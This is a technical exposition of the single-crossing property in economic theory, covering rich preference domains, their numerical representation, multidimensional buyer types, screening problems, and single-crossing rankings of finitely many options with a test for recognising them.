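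The arc works because it runs from one axis to the other. A given buyer prefers bundles near its top to (0, 0) and likes bundles near its bottom less than (0, 0), so her preference must switch somewhere in between. The horizontal line q = 1 also starts with bundles she prefers to (0, 0), but it may never reach one she likes less. The straight line from (0, δ) to (δ, 0) also works. For θq − t, it gives the label δθ/(1 + θ), which is 0.25 when δ = 0.5 and θ = 1.

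### What Theorem 2.1 adds

By the theorem, a rich domain is a linear continuum, and an order-preserving homeomorphism connects it with the real line. This is a stronger result than every preference having its own number.

A linear continuum is a linearly ordered set with more than one member, in which a third member lies between any two different members and every non-empty subset that is bounded above has a least upper bound. In a domain, an upper bound of a set of preferences is a preference that no member of the set exceeds, and the least upper bound is the lowest of these. The labels of a rich domain fill the interval between 0 and δ, which is a linear continuum, so the domain is one too.

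The family θq − t with only rational values of θ has the first property but not the second. The preferences with θ below √2 have many upper bounds in this domain, such as θ = 1.5 and θ = 1.42, but no least one, because for every rational number above √2 there is a smaller one also above √2. Suppose a seller offers (√2/2, 0.5) as the alternative to (0, 0). Buyers with θ below √2 refuse and buyers with θ above √2 accept, but no preference in the domain is indifferent between the two, as one always would be in a rich domain.

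A homeomorphism is a one-to-one map that reaches every point of the target and is continuous in both directions. To talk about continuity, we need to say when preferences are close to each other. The order topology does this using only the order, without a formula for the preferences. A sequence of preferences R₁, R₂, … in a rich domain converges to R if, for every preference below R and every preference above R, all members from some point on lie between the two.

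Under Theorem 2.1, preferences converge exactly when their labels converge, because the labels fill an interval in the right order, so the preferences between two given preferences correspond to the numbers between their labels. The arc produces labels in the interval from 0 to δ, but applying a function to every label s, for example ln(s/(δ − s)), stretches that interval to the whole real line.

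Gaps in the domain can make the labels discontinuous, even though every preference still has one. An example is the domain of preferences θq − t with θ either from 0.5 up to but not including 1, or from 2 to 3. In the order topology of this domain, the preferences with θ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to the one with θ = 2, because they eventually pass every member of the domain below θ = 2. With δ = 0.5, their labels approach 0.354, but the label for θ = 2 is 0.447.

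Behaviour jumps in the same place. The first buyer in this sequence is indifferent between (0, 0) and (0.45, 0.5), the second between (0, 0) and (0.495, 0.5), the third between (0, 0) and (0.4995, 0.5), and so on. These bundles approach (0.5, 0.5), but the buyer with θ = 2 strictly prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0).

In a rich domain, such a jump cannot occur. Goswami proves that if preferences Rₙ converge to R, bundles xₙ to x and bundles yₙ to y, and each Rₙ ranks xₙ and yₙ equally, then R ranks x and y equally. The published proof identifies each indifference curve by the payment at which it reaches q = 1, so it relies on every curve reaching q = 1. Some indifference curves of θq − t/(1 + t) never do.

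The result still holds, and a direct argument avoids the problem. Suppose R preferred y to x. Let y′ be y with a slightly higher payment and slightly lower q, and let x′ be x with a slightly lower payment and slightly higher q, wherever the edge of the diagram leaves room for these changes. This makes y′ slightly worse than y and x′ slightly better than x, but by continuity R still prefers y′ to x′ if the changes are small enough. Once n is large enough, every buyer finds yₙ at least as good as y′ and x′ at least as good as xₙ.

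It remains to show that Rₙ prefers y′ to x′ when n is large. If the two bundles are not diagonal, all buyers rank them the same way. If they are diagonal, then by richness some preference S ranks them equal. R is strictly above or strictly below S, and for large n, Rₙ is on the same side, so by the comparison rule it makes the same choice as R. Then Rₙ prefers yₙ to xₙ, which contradicts the assumption that it ranks them equal. The same argument, with the roles of x and y swapped, covers the case in which R prefers x.

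The theorem also implies that closed intervals of preferences are compact. Any sequence of preferences between R′ and R″ has a subsequence that converges to a preference in that range, possibly R′ or R″ itself. Goswami relies on this, and on the fact that indifference is preserved in the limit, to show that a best mechanism exists for the seller.

### What a label does not mean

A label gives a preference's place in the order, and Goswami warns against calling it a valuation. Labels between 0 and 1 would work as well as labels between 7 and 8, because any strictly increasing function turns valid labels into other valid labels. For the family θq − t with δ = 0.5, the function s/√(0.25 − s²) turns each arc label s back into θ. Conversely, any two order-preserving injections on the same domain differ only by a strictly increasing relabelling, because both put the preferences in the same order.

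Distances between labels therefore depend on the choice of labels. Goswami defines the distance between two preferences as the difference between their labels, which is enough to describe convergence. With the arc labels, θ = 0.5 and θ = 1 are 0.130 apart, while θ = 1 and θ = 2 are 0.094 apart. With θ itself as the label, the distances are 0.5 and 1, so the second pair is further apart.

Averages also depend on the choice of labels. The average of θ = 1 and θ = 2 is 1.5, but the average of their arc labels is the label of a buyer with θ of about 1.34. The median of an odd number of buyers doesn't have this problem, because every increasing relabelling keeps the same buyer in the middle. Goswami defines no addition or multiplication on the domain, so "the preference halfway between these two" has no meaning until someone chooses a set of labels.

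A label also identifies a preference only within a given domain. The preferences √q − t and q − t² have the same indifference curve through (0, 0), q = t², so both have the label 0.455 when δ = 0.5. But they differ elsewhere. A buyer offered (t, q) = (0.5, 0.75) in exchange for (0, 0.25) would refuse with the first preference and accept with the second. The two preferences can share a label because no single-crossing domain contains both.

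T has a clearer meaning than the arc label because it is an amount of money that the buyer would pay. But we still can't infer much from it about other bundles unless we know the domain. The buyers with q − t and q − t² would both pay at most 1 for certainty. For a chance of 0.25, the first would pay at most 0.25 and the second at most 0.5.

### Which linear orders fit into the real numbers

Not every linear order can be represented by numbers. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order of the plane, which orders points the way a dictionary orders words. A point (a, b) comes before (c, d) if a is less than c, or if a equals c and b is less than d.

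Suppose every point had its own real number and later points had larger numbers. For each real a, the number for (a, 1) would be larger than the number for (a, 0), so some rational number would lie between them. If c is larger than a, both numbers for c would be larger than both numbers for a, so the rational number for c would be different. Every real number would then have its own rational number, which is impossible because the rational numbers are countable (they can be put in a list) and the real numbers are not.

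The general theorem identifies which orders avoid this problem. The elements of a linear order can be given real numbers that preserve the order if and only if the order has a countable subset D such that, whenever x comes before y, D contains x, y or an element between them. Birkhoff stated the theorem in 1948 with an incomplete proof, and in 1954 Debreu proved that the condition is sufficient. Economists usually use the theorem to determine whether one person's ranking of bundles has a utility function, but here it is used to give numbers to preferences instead of bundles.

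To see why the condition is sufficient, we list the elements of D as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. We give each x the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all n for which dₙ comes before x, plus the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all n for which dₙ comes before x or equals it. Neither sum falls as we move up the order. If x comes before y and dₙ lies between them or equals one of them, then at least one of the sums includes 1/2ⁿ for y but not for x, so y has the larger number.

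The same method assigns numbers to the preferences in any single-crossing domain of monotone and continuous preferences, without the arc or richness. We first list all the diagonal pairs of bundles with rational coordinates. Each preference's number is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all n for which it ranks the larger bundle of the nth pair at least as high as the smaller one. By the comparison rule, if a lower preference ranks the larger bundle of a pair at least as high as the smaller one, so does a higher preference, and the higher preference's number is therefore at least as large.

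The higher preference also accepts at least one more pair. To find one, we start with a pair of bundles that the lower preference ranks equal and slightly reduce the q of the larger bundle, so that the higher preference still accepts the pair but the lower one does not. We can then shift the coordinates very slightly to make them all rational without changing which preference accepts the pair. The higher preference therefore has the larger sum.

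These sums preserve the order but are much less convenient than arc labels, which change continuously. In a rich domain, some preference is indifferent between the bundles of the nth pair, and every preference below it ranks the smaller one higher, so the sum jumps by at least 1/2ⁿ at that preference. Such jumps occur throughout the order.

Geschke (2016), in *Separable linear orders and universality*, proves that a linear order fits into the real numbers exactly when it is separable and has only countably many jumps. An order is separable if it has a countable subset with a member strictly between any two elements that have anything between them. A jump is a pair of elements with nothing in between. The result corrects the common claim that separability is enough, since the definition of separability places no condition on jumps.

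The counterexample has two copies of every real number x, written (x, 0) and (x, 1), in lexicographic order. The copies of the rational numbers make this order separable. But there is a jump from (x, 0) to (x, 1) for every x, so there are uncountably many jumps. If the order fitted into the real numbers, each jump would again need a different rational number. Geschke also shows that every separable order fits into this doubled real line, so having uncountably many jumps is the only thing that can prevent a separable order from fitting into the real numbers.

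Buyers can form an order of this kind if we give up continuity. For every θ above 0, suppose an eager buyer and a reluctant buyer both rank bundles by θq − t. When two diagonal bundles tie, the eager buyer takes the larger one and the reluctant buyer takes the smaller one. Both rankings are complete, transitive and monotone. Single crossing holds trivially because every tie is broken.

If we order these buyers by which larger bundles they accept, the eager buyer with a given θ comes directly above the reluctant one, and both are below everyone with a larger θ. This is the doubled order restricted to positive numbers. On the arc with δ = 0.5, the two buyers with θ = 1 both accept payments below 0.354 and refuse payments above it. They disagree only about the bundle at the switching point, so the arc gives them the same number. No other assignment of real numbers can represent this order either,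 because each θ would again need its own rational number.

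## Can people who differ in several respects still be placed on one line?

Buyers can differ in many ways, such as how much they want an object, how much they mind paying, and how they feel about a small chance of winning. A modeller usually gives each difference its own parameter in the utility formula. The number of parameters doesn't determine whether the buyers fit on one line, because the crossing order compares rankings of bundles, and several parameters may affect a ranking only through a single number.

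### Two parameters, one number

Suppose a buyer ranks bundles by θ√q − αt², where θ measures how much she wants the object and α how much she minds paying, both positive. Dividing this by α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives k√q − t², with k = θ/α. A buyer with θ = 1 and α = 0.5 has k = 2, and so does a buyer with θ = 2 and α = 1. They therefore rank all bundles the same way, and both would pay at most √2, about 1.41, for certainty.

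If θ ranges from 1 to 2 and α from 0.5 to 1, the pairs (θ, α) fill a rectangle. Pairs with the same k lie on a straight line through (0, 0) and have the same preference. The two-dimensional rectangle therefore gives a one-dimensional set of preferences, with k running from 1 to 4.

This set is single-crossing by the same argument as for θq − t², with √q in place of q. The crossing order follows k.

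### Goswami's two-parameter example

Goswami combines two families of preferences: θ√q − t² with 0 < θ ≤ 2, and 2√q − αt² with 0 < α ≤ 1. They have one member in common, 2√q − t². He proves that the union is single-crossing and rich, then claims that no single payoff parameter, by which he means a number in the utility formula, describes it.

To support the claim, he tries to label each preference with a number from its formula. He could use 2 for either 2√q − t² or 2√q − t²/2. If he uses it for 2√q − t², he can use 1/2 for 2√q − t²/2. That leaves only 1 for √q/2 − t², so he can't also use 1 for √q − t².

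This argument shows that the coefficients don't identify preferences unambiguously when the formulas are written this way, but not that the buyers differ in two respects that matter for their choices. Dividing 2√q − αt² by α gives (2/α)√q − t², and 2/α takes every value from 2 upwards as α falls from 1 towards 0. The union is therefore the family k√q − t² with all k above 0. The four preferences in Goswami's argument have k = 2, 4, 1/2 and 1. In *Strategy-proof Selling*, he uses the same family, with θ in place of k, as one of his single-parameter examples.

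Goswami also describes a version with three formulas: θ√q − t² with θ up to 1, √q − αt² with α from 1/2 up to 1, and δ√q − t²/2 with δ of at least 1. Each can be rescaled to k√q − t², with k equal to θ, 1/α and 2δ respectively, so together they again cover all k above 0.

In Goswami's interpretation, a buyer who values the object highly enough, at θ = 2, begins to mind each payment less. Buyers may feel this way, but their choices over bundles cannot confirm it, since 2√q − t²/2 and 4√q − t² rank all bundles identically. In a later example about mechanisms, Goswami replaces α by β = 1/α. First θ rises from 1 to 2 with β at 1, and then β rises from 1 to 2 with θ at 2. The product θβ rises from 1 to 4 along this path, so it could replace both parameters.

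The claim fails for every rich single-crossing domain, not just this one. Each preference in such a domain has its own label s, and there is a utility function that depends only on the bundle and s. The indifference curve through a bundle, followed down and to the left, reaches the edge of the diagram at either (0, q′) or (t′, 0). The bundle's utility is q′ in the first case and −t′ in the second. Better bundles get higher numbers because the bundles on the edge get steadily worse from (0, 1) down to (0, 0) and then to the right along the horizontal axis. In the family k√q − t², for example, the bundle (1, 0.25) has a utility of 0.028 for k = 3 and −0.707 for k = 1.

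### Preferences spliced from two families

Goswami is still right that the single-crossing property doesn't require a formula. He illustrates this with preferences spliced together at a cutoff probability.

He starts from q^δ − t with δ between 1/4 and 1/3, which is part of a family that violates single crossing. The violation comes from low probabilities. An indifference curve has slope q^(1−δ)/δ at height q, so a higher δ makes the curve flatter when q is above e⁻³ (about 0.05) but steeper when q is below e⁻⁴ (about 0.018).

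Goswami therefore picks a cutoff above e⁻³ and keeps only the part of each curve above it. Below it, he continues each curve as a straight line from the family θq − t, where θ rises with δ from 1/8 to 1/2. A higher δ now gives a flatter curve at every q, so any two curves meet at most once. With a cutoff of 0.1, the buyer with δ = 1/4 would pay at most 0.45 for certainty and the buyer with δ = 1/3 at most 0.59, instead of 1 each.

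The utility function of a spliced preference can be expressed in terms of the two original formulas if we add a constant to one of them, although Goswami writes that it cannot. For δ = 1/3 and a cutoff of 0.1, the function is q/2 − t up to the cutoff and q^(1/3) − t − 0.414 above it, and the two parts are equal at q = 0.1. θ is a fixed function of δ here, so δ alone identifies each preference, although Goswami calls the family parametrically two-dimensional because it uses both.

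A modeller could equally well draw the curves by hand and check whether any two meet twice. This option matters most when arithmetic on q makes no sense. Goswami considers the case in which q is the quality of a good. We can label quality grades with numbers between 0 and 1, but adding or multiplying the labels may be meaningless, in which case θq − t is meaningless too. Buyers can still rank combinations of payment and quality, and their indifference curves can still cross at most once.

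### Two parameters that do not merge

Suppose that buyers rank bundles by θ√q + ηq − t, where θ and η are nonnegative and not both zero. A buyer would pay at most θ + η for certainty and at most θ/2 + η/4 for a chance of 1/4. These two amounts determine θ and η, so each pair (θ, η) is a different preference, and buyers' choices can reveal both numbers. For example, if the amounts are 1 and 0.3, then θ = 0.2 and η = 0.8.

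The set includes √q − t and q − t, which cannot be ordered. Every buyer with θ + η = 1 is indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but a single-crossing domain can contain only one such preference.

Each of these buyers can be given a different number, since one-to-one maps from the plane into the line exist, but no such map is continuous. Suppose a continuous map gave every pair in a rectangle its own number. The numbers would fill an interval. Removing a pair whose number lies inside that interval would leave the rest of the rectangle connected but split its numbers into two separate pieces, which is impossible because a continuous map keeps a connected set connected. Some buyers with almost identical preferences must therefore get numbers that are not close together.

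Some pairs of buyers can still be ordered. An extra unit of q is worth θ/(2√q) + η to a buyer. The difference between two buyers in this amount, multiplied by 2√q, is Δθ + 2Δη√q, where Δθ and Δη are the differences in their parameters. This expression moves steadily from Δθ at q = 0 to Δθ + 2Δη at q = 1, so it changes sign in between only if these two values have opposite signs. One buyer therefore ranks above another exactly when her θ and θ + 2η are both at least as high and at least one of them is higher. A buyer with utility √q − t has 1 for both numbers, while a buyer with utility q − t has 0 and 2, so these two cannot be ordered. If η equals θ for everyone in a population, both numbers rise together and everyone fits on one line.

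Even when people can't be placed on one line, their preferences can have a weaker structure. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2024) study preferences for which, if two types pick the same option from a menu, every type on the straight line between them picks it too, setting ties aside. A type is a list of parameters, such as (θ, η). The formula θ√q + ηq − t has this property. The types that prefer (t, q) = (0.3, 0.25) to (0, 0) lie on one side of the line θ/2 + η/4 = 0.3, and those that prefer (1, 1) to (0.3, 0.25) lie on one side of θ/2 + 3η/4 = 0.7.

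These two lines aren't parallel. If the dividing lines for all pairs of bundles were parallel, one weighted sum of θ and η would determine the whole ranking, and Kartik and Kleiner would call the preferences one-dimensional. They take the parameters as given, so θ√q − αt² isn't one-dimensional in their sense, because the ranking depends on the ratio θ/α, which isn't a weighted sum of θ and α. It would be one-dimensional if the parameters were ln θ and ln α.

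Convex choice makes it easier for a mechanism designer to ensure that one type doesn't gain by imitating another. The designer only has to check that types on the line between them don't gain by imitating close neighbours. Kartik and Kleiner prove that, apart from a condition on ties, this shortcut works on every such line only if choice is convex.

### Two groups of buyers

Goswami also considers a seller facing a buyer whose preferences come from the union of two single-crossing domains. Square-root buyers rank bundles by θ√q − t/2, and cube-root buyers rank them by θq^(1/3) − t/3. The buyer is equally likely to belong to either group, and θ is uniformly distributed between 1 and 5 in both.

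Each group is single-crossing on its own, but the two groups combined are not. A square-root buyer with θ = 3 and a cube-root buyer with θ = 2 would both pay at most 6 for certainty, so both are indifferent between (0, 0) and (6, 1). For a chance of 1/2, the square-root buyer would pay at most 4.24 and the cube-root buyer at most 4.76.

Suppose first that the seller can see which group the buyer belongs to. Goswami shows that the best mechanism for each group is then a fixed price for the whole object. A square-root buyer will pay up to 2θ. If the seller sets the price so that only buyers above some cutoff θ accept, average revenue is 2θ(5 − θ)/4, which is highest at θ = 2.5. The best cutoff is the same for cube-root buyers, who will pay up to 3θ.

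| Buyers | Best price | Chance of a sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root group, known | 5 | 0.625 | 3.13 |
| Cube-root group, known | 7.5 | 0.625 | 4.69 |
| Group unknown, one price | 6 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

If the seller knows each buyer's group, it earns 3.91 on average. If only the buyers know their group, the seller cannot keep both prices, because cube-root buyers would claim to be in the square-root group and pay 5 instead of 7.5.

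A single price p between 3 and 10 earns

p[(5 − p/2) + (5 − p/3)]/8 = p(10 − 5p/6)/8,

which is highest at p = 6. Half of the square-root buyers and three quarters of the cube-root buyers accept this price, and the expected revenue of 3.75 is 4 per cent below the average with known groups.

Goswami compares the seller's revenue of 3.75 with the 4.69 from cube-root buyers alone, and concludes that a wider spread of behaviour need not benefit a seller. Most of the loss occurs because square-root buyers are willing to pay less, which would lower revenue to 3.91 even if the seller could tell the groups apart. The further fall to 3.75 comes from hidden information, which forces the seller to charge both groups the same price.

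When the seller offers only the whole object, buyers from both groups can be placed on one line by the most they would pay to get it for certain. The square-root buyer with θ = 3 and the cube-root buyer with θ = 2 then behave identically. They behave differently only when the seller also offers smaller chances of winning. Whether people fit on one line therefore depends on the available bundles as well as on their preferences.

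### An order that holds for lotteries

People sometimes choose between lotteries over bundles. For example, a bidder who doesn't know the other bids cannot tell which bundle her bid will bring. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, asked which utility functions keep people in order when they may choose between any two lotteries. Each person has a type θ, and the sign of the utility difference between any two options must never change back as θ rises.

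Preferences over sure outcomes can satisfy this requirement when preferences over lotteries do not. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, θ lies between −1 and 1 and there are three outcomes. Outcome 0 gives everyone a utility of 0, outcome 2 gives everyone 2, and outcome 1 gives θ² + 1/2, which is always between 0.5 and 1.5. Everyone therefore ranks the three outcomes the same way. But an even chance of outcome 0 or outcome 2 has an expected utility of 1, so people with θ near −1 or 1 prefer to get outcome 1 with certainty, and those in the middle prefer the gamble.

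The requirement holds for all lotteries if and only if the utility of option a for type θ has the form

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ).

Here g₁ and g₂ are two scores that everyone agrees on for each option, while f₁ and f₂ are the weights that a type puts on them. The term h(θ) doesn't affect choices. Each weight may change sign at most once, and the two must be "ratio ordered". If f₂ is always positive, this means f₁/f₂ only rises or only falls with θ. Options may have many features, but people can disagree only about the balance between two overall scores, and that balance must shift in one direction along the line.

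To see why there are only two scores, suppose there is a lowest and a highest type. Take three reference options and any fourth option. In general, we can form two different lotteries over these four such that the lowest and the highest type are both indifferent between them. Every type in between must then be indifferent too, or the sign of the difference in expected utility would change and change back. The utility of the fourth option is therefore a weighted sum of the other three utilities, with the same weights for every type. The weights sum to 1, so two of them determine the third, and those two are the scores g₁ and g₂.

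The families θq − t and k√q − t² both have the required form. In the first, the scores are q and −t, and the weights are θ and 1. The spliced preferences don't have this form if buyers judge a lottery by its expected utility under the spliced formula, because two scores shared by all buyers cannot produce q^δ for three different values of δ. These buyers are in order when they compare bundles, but not when they compare all lotteries over bundles.

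The result is also restrictive for people who want an outcome x as close as possible to their own ideal point θ. If their utility is −|x − θ|^z, the result allows only z = 2. Utility is then −(x − θ)² = 2θx − x² − θ², which depends on the outcome through the two scores x and x².

Even people who differ in a single number cannot always be placed on one line. Suppose they differ only in patience. Someone with discount factor d values a payment of 1 at d if it comes in one year and at d² if it comes in two. Kartik and colleagues show that such people cannot be placed on one line when the choices include all payment streams with three or more dates. For example, suppose plan A pays 45 now and 100 in two years, and plan B pays 140 in one year. People with d below 0.5 or above 0.9 prefer A, while those in between prefer B.

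| Discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 61 | 56 | A |
| 0.7 | 94 | 98 | B |
| 0.95 | 135.25 | 133 | A |

The least and the most patient choose A, while the person in between chooses B.

Kartik and Kleiner extend the analysis to types with several parameters. They assume that the parameters can take any real values, that utility is differentiable in them and that no type is indifferent between all options. Directional single crossing, which essentially amounts to convex choice, then holds over all lotteries in only two cases. Either the preferences are one-dimensional, or they can be represented by a utility function that multiplies each parameter by a score of the option, then adds up these products and a further score of the option. The formula θ√q + ηq − t is an example of the second case.

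### Selling to buyers with several hidden characteristics

In a screening problem, a seller or regulator offers a menu to people whose preferences it cannot observe, and they sort themselves by what they choose. Such problems are much easier to solve when one number summarises each person's preferences.

*Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) studies a market where people differ in how much they value a good and how much they value money. Someone with values of 6 and 2 ranks bundles by 6q − 2t, where q is the quantity of the good and t is the payment. Someone with values of 3 and 1 ranks them by 3q − t. Both would pay at most 3 units of money for a unit of the good, so no mechanism can make them choose differently unless they are indifferent between options. The ratio of the two values, called the rate of substitution, fully describes each person's preferences.

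How much each person values money still matters to a planner who wants to help those who need it most, and the planner can learn something about this from people's willingness to trade. At a given price, people who agree to sell tend to value money more than people who agree to buy. Dworczak and colleagues find that when inequality among sellers is large, it can be best to pay sellers more than the market-clearing price and ration who may sell.

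Competition between two firms can also reduce two characteristics to one. In *Screening Under Competition* (2026), a buyer has a separate valuation for each firm's good, but only the difference between the valuations matters strategically. A buyer who must choose one of two goods needs only to compare the difference in value with the difference in price. The reduction fails with more than two firms, because a choice among three goods already depends on two differences in value.

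The preferences θ√q + ηq − t cannot be reduced in this way. Abdul Halim and Pass (2025), in *Multi-to One-Dimensional Screening and Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, consider buyers with several characteristics and goods that differ in only one respect, such as q. The problem becomes one-dimensional if the characteristics affect the value of every good only through a common index. In the ratio example, this index is θ/α, which the seller can calculate before setting prices.

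Without an index, the seller can still group buyers who choose the same good, but the groups depend on the prices, and the seller would need to know the groups to find the best prices. Suppose the seller charges 2q² for a chance of q. Every buyer with θ + η = 1 then chooses q = 0.25, so the buyers with utilities √q − t and q − t are in the same group. If the seller charges q² instead, the first chooses about 0.40 and the second chooses 0.5, so they are in different groups.

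Abdul Halim and Pass look for cases where this circle is manageable. They call a solution with finitely many goods nested if, roughly, no buyer is indifferent among three or more goods. The menu (0, 0), (0.3, 0.25) and (1, 1) lacks this property, because the buyer with θ = 0.2 and η = 0.8 is indifferent among all three. A buyer with θ = 0 and η = 1.1 would rather have nothing than (0.3, 0.25), but takes (1, 1), while a buyer with θ = 0.8 and η = 0 takes (0.3, 0.25). For two-dimensional buyers, they give conditions under which the seller's best prices are nested. The seller can then find those prices with a closed formula or a simple numerical calculation, even though the buyers do not fit on one line.

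## How is the condition stated and tested when there are finitely many options?

People often choose from a short list, such as the candidates in an election or the homes available in a town. The options may not involve a payment or quantity, in which case there is no diagram in which to draw indifference curves. Instead, each person ranks the options, and the single-crossing property becomes a condition on the rankings. The ranking abc puts a first, b second and c third. Such a ranking is strict, meaning it has no ties.

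### The definition for rankings

A set of strict rankings is single-crossing if we can list the rankings so that, for each pair of options, all those that place one option higher come before all those that place the other higher. One of these groups may be empty, but the same list has to work for every pair.

Indifference curves that cross once produce such lists. For example, suppose buyers have utility θq − t and the menu, written as (t, q) pairs, is a = (0, 0), b = (0.2, 0.4) and c = (0.8, 0.8). The buyer with θ = 0.5 is indifferent between a and b, the buyer with θ = 1 between a and c, and the buyer with θ = 1.5 between b and c. The ranking of the menu changes only at these three values of θ.

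| θ | Ranking | Pair that has just switched |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | abc | none |
| 0.5 to 1 | bac | a and b |
| 1 to 1.5 | bca | a and c |
| above 1.5 | cba | b and c |

The same happens for any menu and any single-crossing domain of monotone and continuous preferences. By the comparison rule, if one preference ranks the larger of two diagonal bundles above the other, so does every higher preference. Therefore, if we list the rankings in the crossing order, each diagonal pair switches at most once, and the other pairs never switch. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) suggests drawing a line for each option that follows its position from one ranking to the next. In a single-crossing list, any two of these lines cross at most once.

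The finite condition is easier to satisfy than the one for curves, because it doesn't fix in advance which option of a pair is the larger. Any two rankings satisfy it, since a pair of options can't switch order twice in a list of two rankings. For example, take the bundles a = (0, 0), b = (0.4, 0.25) and c = (1.1, 1). The buyer with √q − t ranks them bac, and the buyer with q − t ranks them acb. The first buyer prefers the larger bundle from a and b but the smaller one from b and c, and the second buyer does the opposite. Their two rankings satisfy the finite condition even though their curves can cross twice.

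Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, also orders the options, and requires that once a ranking in the list places the larger option of a pair above the smaller, every later ranking does too. This excludes nothing further if we choose the order of the options ourselves, because we can call an option larger if it stands lower in the first ranking. If the options come with an order of their own, as bundles do, the requirement is stricter. For example, the rankings bac and acb fail it if the order is a < b < c.

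### Counting swaps

Each ranking in a single-crossing list can be labeled by the number of pairs on which it disagrees with the first ranking. For the list abc, bac, bca, cba, the labels are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

This labelling is an order-preserving injection. A pair of options that has switched never switches back, so the number of switched pairs cannot fall as we move along the list. Two different rankings disagree on at least one pair, so the number rises at every step.

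The labels also limit the length of the list. With m options there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so every label is a whole number from 0 to m(m−1)/2. A single-crossing set therefore contains at most

m(m−1)/2 + 1

different rankings. That is 4 for three options and 7 for four. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, give an example with four options that reaches the limit.

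| Ranking | Label | Pair that has just switched |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0 | none |
| bacd | 1 | a and b |
| bcad | 2 | a and c |
| cbad | 3 | b and c |
| cbda | 4 | a and d |
| cdba | 5 | b and d |
| dcba | 6 | c and d |

Each ranking turns into the next when two neighbouring options trade places, and the last ranking is the reverse of the first. The survey describes a construction that reaches the limit for any m. The first option moves down one place at a time until it is last, then the second option moves down until it is just above the first, and so on.

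A shorter single-crossing list can always be extended to the full length. If two consecutive rankings disagree on several pairs, then some two options that are adjacent in the earlier ranking have the opposite order in the later one. Swapping only these two in the earlier ranking gives a new ranking that fits between them. If the last ranking isn't yet the reverse of the first, a similar swap extends the list at its end. A full list is therefore the counterpart of a rich domain for bundles, because neither has gaps.

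Unlike differences between arc labels, the difference between two swap counts measures the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. This distance depends on the menu, since a new option adds new pairs.

### Ordered people and ordered options

Single crossing places people on a line, but economists and political scientists often use a different condition, single-peakedness, which places the options on one. A set of rankings is single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that each person likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. For instance, someone whose favourite tax rate is 20 per cent should prefer 40 per cent to 70 per cent.

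The seven rankings in the table are also single-peaked when the options are ordered a, b, c, d. An eighth ranking, bcda, is single-peaked in the same order, but adding it violates single crossing. Both bcda and cbad disagree with abcd on three pairs, and two different rankings in a single-crossing list that starts with abcd cannot disagree with it on the same number of pairs. Starting from the other end of the list doesn't help, and no other ranking can be at an end, because abcd and dcba disagree on all six pairs and so must be the two ends.

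Rankings can be single-crossing but not single-peaked if b is a bad enough deal. Suppose a buyer's utility is θq − t, where q is the chance of winning and t is the payment, and let (q, t) be (0, 0) for a, (0.4, 0.6) for b and (0.8, 0.8) for c. As θ rises, the buyer's ranking changes from abc to acb, then cab, then cba. Everyone who wants to pay for a chance of winning prefers c to b, so b is nobody's favourite. Each option comes last in some ranking. In a single-peaked set, only the two options at the ends of the line can come last, so no arrangement of a, b and c makes these rankings single-peaked.

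According to the survey, a single-crossing set of rankings can fail to be single-peaked only if some option is nobody's favourite.

Single-peakedness allows many more rankings at once than single-crossing does. A given line of m options has 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings, which is 8 for four options and 512 for ten. A single-crossing set of rankings of ten options contains at most 46.

### Sorting a list of rankings

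Suppose we are given n different rankings of m options, listed in no particular order. Trying every order of the rankings would take far too long, since even 20 rankings can be ordered in more than 10¹⁸ ways. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a much faster test.

1. Pick any ranking, and find the one that disagrees with it on the most pairs. Call that one v₁.
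2. Sort all the rankings by the number of pairs on which they disagree with v₁. Call the sorted list v₁, v₂, …, vₙ.
3. Write d(u, v) for the number of pairs on which u and v disagree. For each i from 2 to n − 1, check that d(v₁, vᵢ) + d(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) = d(v₁, vᵢ₊₁). If every equation holds, the sorted list is single-crossing. If one fails, no order works.

The first step finds an end of the list. In a single-crossing list, the number of disagreements with a given ranking rises as we move away from it in either direction, so the ranking furthest from it is at one end. The second step sorts by the swap-count labels, which puts a single-crossing list in the right order. The third step checks for pairs that switch back. Such a pair counts once in d(v₁, vᵢ) and once in d(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁), but not at all in d(v₁, vᵢ₊₁), so the sum of the first two distances is larger than the third.

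The rankings bca, cba, abc and bac form a single-crossing set. If we start from bca, the furthest ranking is abc, with two disagreements. Sorting by disagreements with abc gives abc, bac, bca, cba, and the equations 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 hold. For abc, bca and cab, any two rankings disagree on two pairs. In any order, the equation would be 2 + 2 = 2, which is false, so the set is not single-crossing.

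The test also shows that the order is unique except for its direction, because the labels determine the rest of the order once we know which ranking comes first.

Counting disagreements with a fast algorithm, instead of checking all m(m−1)/2 pairs, makes the running time proportional to nm√(log m). The best earlier method took time proportional to nm log m. Reading the rankings alone takes time proportional to nm, so little further improvement is possible.

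### Two patterns that rule out single crossing

When a set of rankings is not single-crossing, a few of the rankings are enough to prove it. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger showed in 2013 that every such set contains at least one of two small patterns.

One of the patterns consists of two pairs of options and four rankings, one for each possible way to order the options within both pairs. The following rankings are an example.

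| Ranking | From b and c | From a and d |
|---|---|---|
| bcad | b | a |
| bcda | b | d |
| cbad | c | a |
| cbda | c | d |

The rankings bcad, bcda, cbad and cbda, written from best to worst, are all single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, but no ordering of them is single-crossing. In a single-crossing list, the preference between any two options switches at most once. For b and c, this requires bcad and bcda to be in one half of the list and cbad and cbda in the other. For a and d, it requires bcad and cbad to be in one half and bcda and cbda in the other. The list divides into a first and second half in only one way, so no order meets both requirements.

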